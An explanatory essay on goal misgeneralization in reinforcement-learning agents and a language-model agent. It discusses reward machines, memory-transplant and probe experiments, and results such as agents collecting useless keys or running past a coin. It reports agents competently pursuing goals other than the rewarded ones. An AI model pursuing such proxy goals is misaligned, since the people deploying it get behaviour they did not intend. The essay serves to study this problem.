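*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a policy is goal-directed by comparing how likely a trajectory would be under a policy that pursues some goal and under an arbitrary policy. In a small gridworld, a policy that went efficiently to the wrong cell had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorized a single path and got lost elsewhere had a 7 per cent probability.

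However, every candidate goal in that calculation was a single cell. A coffee agent's detour to the machine would count against the goal "reach the office", and its departure from the machine would count against "reach the machine". An agent with a staged goal could therefore appear to act out of habit if the candidates included no staged goals.

### Two agents that behave alike in training

An example makes the first two rivals easier to compare. Two agents see their position and know the layout, and in training they always start in cell (4,6). The stage agent remembers whether it has fetched coffee. It heads for the coffee machine until it has, and then for the office. The clock agent remembers only whether it has made a move. It heads for the coffee machine on its first move and for the office after that. Both go left, right, down, down and earn a reward of 1 every time.

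The table shows what they do when something changes.

| Change | Stage agent | Clock agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts one cell further right, in (5,6) | left, left, right, down, down; reward 1 | left, down, down; reward 0 |
| The coffee spills on the way to the office | continues to the office | continues to the office |
| An agent at the start receives the memory of one that has just fetched coffee | goes down | goes down |
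| An agent in (4,6) with coffee receives the memory of one that started in (5,6) and has moved once | goes left | goes down |

On the longer walk, the agents behave differently after one move. The clock agent moves from (5,6) to (4,6) and then heads for the office, though it doesn't have the coffee yet.

The spill does not separate them. The stage agent remembers that it *fetched* coffee, and a spill doesn't change that. The reward machine from the first section has no event for a spill either, so it would still give a reward of 1 when the agent arrived with an empty cup. Only an agent whose variable meant "holding coffee" would go back for more. The spill therefore tests whether the variable records that the agent fetched coffee or that it has coffee now. If the agent goes back, this supports the first rival, that it uses its memory to pursue the simple goal of having coffee at the office.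 If it carries on, the result is ambiguous, because an agent that never met a spill in training may not recognize one.

Transplanting memory has a similar problem. The obvious experiment is to take the memory from an ordinary run just after the pick-up and insert it into an agent that is about to start. Whether the memory represents "has fetched coffee" or "has made a move", the agent then walks to the office empty-handed, because the two become true together in ordinary runs. The experiment therefore shows that the agent uses its memory, but doesn't show what the memory represents.

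The last row of the table avoids this by using memory from a run in which the two differ. The donor has moved once but has no coffee. Both donor and recipient are in (4,6), so any record of position in the transplanted memory is still correct. The stage agent now goes back for coffee it already has, while the clock agent goes down as usual.

Two of the rival explanations could also account for this result. An agent with the fixed goal of bringing coffee to the office would also go back if it falsely believed that its hands were empty. So would an agent with a habit of going left whenever the variable is set to "no coffee". Repeating the transplant with the usual route blocked would test for the habit. If the agent found a new route, as the edited Sokoban agents did when they filled in the rest of a plan, a simple habit could not explain it. Still, no transplant of this kind can distinguish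 a changed goal from a false belief.

### What behaviour alone can identify

The longer walk needs no access to the network, so how much could one learn about a staged goal just by watching? *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) answers this precisely for an ideal case. The observer knows how the environment works, which event each cell produces, and how likely the agent is to take each action in each cell after each sequence of events. The observer sees neither the rewards nor the state of the reward machine. The agent is optimal for a reward that includes a bonus for randomness, so it tries every action now and then.

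If an agent acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different states of its reward machine. For example, if an agent in cell (4,6) usually goes left before the event "coffee" and down after it, its reward machine must have at least two states. The method uses a solver to find the smallest machine that separates all such pairs of histories, then finds rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal.

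The recovered machine is correct up to policy-equivalence. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies choose actions with the same probabilities after every history that can occur in that environment. For an environment with $|S|$ states and a machine with at most $u_{\max}$ states, it is enough to know the agent's behaviour after histories of up to

$$\ell = |S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

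events. The coffee grid has 108 cells and its machine has three states, which gives $108 \times 3^2 = 972$.

The formula comes from comparing the true machine and the recovered one as they run side by side. There are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations of a cell and one state from each machine, so a longer history must visit some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between those visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any disagreement between the machines therefore already shows up in a history within the limit. Much shorter histories are often enough. In a task of patrolling four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells, the formula gives 256 events, but Shehab and colleagues recovered the machine from histories of six.

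Policy-equivalent machines can differ in ways that matter. In another of their examples, a robot should stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. It earns 1 at every step after succeeding, but if it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. Its actions after either outcome don't affect its reward, so it then acts at random. The researchers found more than 1,000 machines consistent with this behaviour when they allowed four states, and with three they found one that need not distinguish success from failure. This is possible because a single large reward for succeeding would justify the same earlier choices as an endless series of small ones.

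A follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), drops the assumption that the observer knows which event each cell produces. The same limit on history length applies, and the observer can ask how the agent would continue particular trajectories instead of collecting every trajectory.

These methods would expose the clock agent, whose machine changes state after the first step whatever happens. (Most of the examples in the 2025 paper also assume that repeating an event doesn't change the machine's state. This speeds up the search but rules out any clock that has to count two or more identical steps.)

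The methods cannot rule out the first rival, because the number of states the machine needs depends on what the observer counts as part of the environment. The behaviour requires several states if the observer's description leaves out whether the agent is holding coffee, but if the description includes it, a one-state machine that rewards arriving at the office with coffee is enough. The methods exclude the third rival only by assuming that the agent's behaviour is optimal for some reward.

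The observer also needs the right histories, not just many of them. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that if two models of an environment give the same probability to every history that can occur under the policy that collects the data, no amount of that data changes the odds between them. The same reasoning applies to models of an agent. Visiting every state is not enough. In their example, one model remembers a signal and the other does not. The policy reaches both of the states that store the signal, but it always waits, so it never takes the one action whose outcome depends on the signal.

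Their algorithm runs the two models side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states where their predictions differ. In ordinary training, the two coffee agents reach only the pairs "not fetched, not moved" and "fetched, moved", so more of these episodes would not help tell them apart. A single episode that reaches "not fetched, moved" is enough, and starting the agent in (5,6) produces one.

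### Keys, chests and a competent agent with the wrong goal

An agent can have all the information it needs about the state of its task and still pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the agent stays competent in a new situation but seems to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In the best-known example from Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on video game levels with a coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

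Their keys-and-chests task comes closer to having stages. The agent moves through a maze and picks up keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that show which keys it already has.

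A faulty memory cannot explain this, because the network had no recurrence and the icons showed how many keys the agent was holding. A good agent should stop collecting once it has a key for every remaining chest, but that never happened in training. In a level with $k$ keys and $2k$ chests, an agent that has opened $o$ chests holds at most $k - o$ keys, while $2k - o$ chests remain. It is always at least $k$ keys short, so another key is always useful.

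A probe for the number of keys could therefore work equally well on an agent that values chests and on one that values keys. The two agents use that number differently, but the difference shows only when keys are plentiful.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examined how many such levels training needs. They used a gridworld where most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The networks again had no recurrence. Under standard training, the agents misgeneralized unless around 10 per cent of training levels had many keys.

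Rare failures lower the average return only slightly. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and an agent fails completely in 1 per cent of levels, its average return is only 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best can produce this agent, which may earn nothing in a setting where those levels are the norm.

Their alternative is to train on the levels with the highest regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable one. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mix of the available levels. This guarantee assumes that the agent sees everything relevant. It is weaker for agents with a partial view, for which memory matters, because some regret may be unavoidable. Once an agent's regret on other levels is below that unavoidable amount, the method provides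 no incentive to improve on them.

In practice, the method also depends on a good estimate of the best achievable return. On the keys and chests task, a version that used the highest return so far as its estimate did worse than standard training, probably because agents rarely get a high return by chance when there are few chests. With the exact value, the method worked for every nonzero share of many-key levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

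The coin game also shows that an agent may not have a single goal. The agents had one output that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The reward estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The action output had apparently learned "go right", while the reward estimate had learned "be at the wall". An experimenter who decoded progress from the reward estimate would have been wrong about where the agent was going.

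### Goals learned one after another

An agent's goals also depend on what it learned to pursue earlier in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then trained most of them again with another object. It tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

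The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For 90 per cent of held-out pairs, giving each object a score for each agent correctly predicted which of the two objects the agent would choose more often. Features from the first phase kept some of their value after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

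Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target. In a simplified version, the target is 1, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
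| Black cross only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At the start of the second phase, the black cross is already worth 0.50 because of its shape, so each of its features has to rise by only 0.25. Red's value doesn't change. Afterwards, the model assigns a higher value to a red ring than to a black one, although it was trained most recently on a black object. In the trained agents, shape generally mattered more than colour.

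The order of the phases affected some agents, especially when their objects shared a feature. It mattered much less across all agents, since a version of the model that ignored the order predicted their choices almost as well as the full model.

None of these tasks had stages, but the results suggest how a staged goal could go wrong. A designer might first train an agent to fetch coffee and then to deliver it. If fetching coffee kept a value of its own, the agent might go back for more coffee when it should be delivering, even if the probe for "carrying" still worked perfectly.

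### A language model in a gridworld

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies similar questions in GPT-OSS-20B, which navigated grids described in text. In one version, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. The prompt showed the whole grid and stated whether the model was carrying the key, so the task required no memory. The model reached the goal every time.

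*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that when researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The paper suggests that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. As with keys and chests, the model had a correct record of its progress but still moved towards an object it did not need.

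The study also tried to separate mistaken beliefs from different goals. A small neural probe decoded the model's map of the grid from its activations with about 70 per cent accuracy. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a different goal. But the decoded maps had errors of their own. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid in 61 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on grid size.

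Interventions did not settle whether the model uses this map. The experiments changed the position of the agent or the goal so that the model had to make a different move, then copied activations between the original and changed versions. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did, but only at the words that described the grid or at the last position before the answer. Copying at the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid, and copying at the last position is close to giving it the answer, so neither result identifies an intermediate map or goal. The single-layer failures don't show that the map is unused, because the information may be spread across several layers.

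### Is the variable part of the goal?

The case for saying yes is strongest when the environment does not show which stage of the task the agent has reached. In the patrol task, the rooms look the same whether or not the agent has visited them, so a variable that means "room C next" describes only what the agent still has to do. Without that variable, we could not predict where the agent would go from a given cell. If changing it to "room D next" makes the agent take a sensible route to D from anywhere on the grid, a reward machine predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations better than any fixed destination does.

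One argument against inferring an agent's goals from its progress tracking is that the tests can recover a reward machine's semiautomaton but not its rewards. A probe tests for the machine's states, and the transition test checks its transition rule. An agent that delivers coffee and one that avoids the office whenever it has coffee could share the same semiautomaton despite having opposite goals.

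An agent can also have a goal without an internal variable that tracks progress toward it. The key icons on the screen and the line in the prompt about carrying the key record progress outside the network, and moving that record into the network's activations would not change what the agent pursues. Agents can even earn high reward when a probe finds little of the task state, as happened on two of Allchin's automata.

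For the coffee task, the case against seems stronger, because holding coffee is a fact about the world that the agent could observe if its hands were visible. To test this, one could train an agent with its hands visible in only some episodes, then insert the memory "carrying" while it can see that its hands are empty. If it goes to the coffee machine, what it sees can correct the variable, as one would expect of knowledge. If it walks to the office anyway, the variable works more like a stage in a procedure, which continues regardless of the facts. In both cases, finding out what the agent pursues within each stage takes further tests, such as moving the office or leaving out more coffee than it needs.
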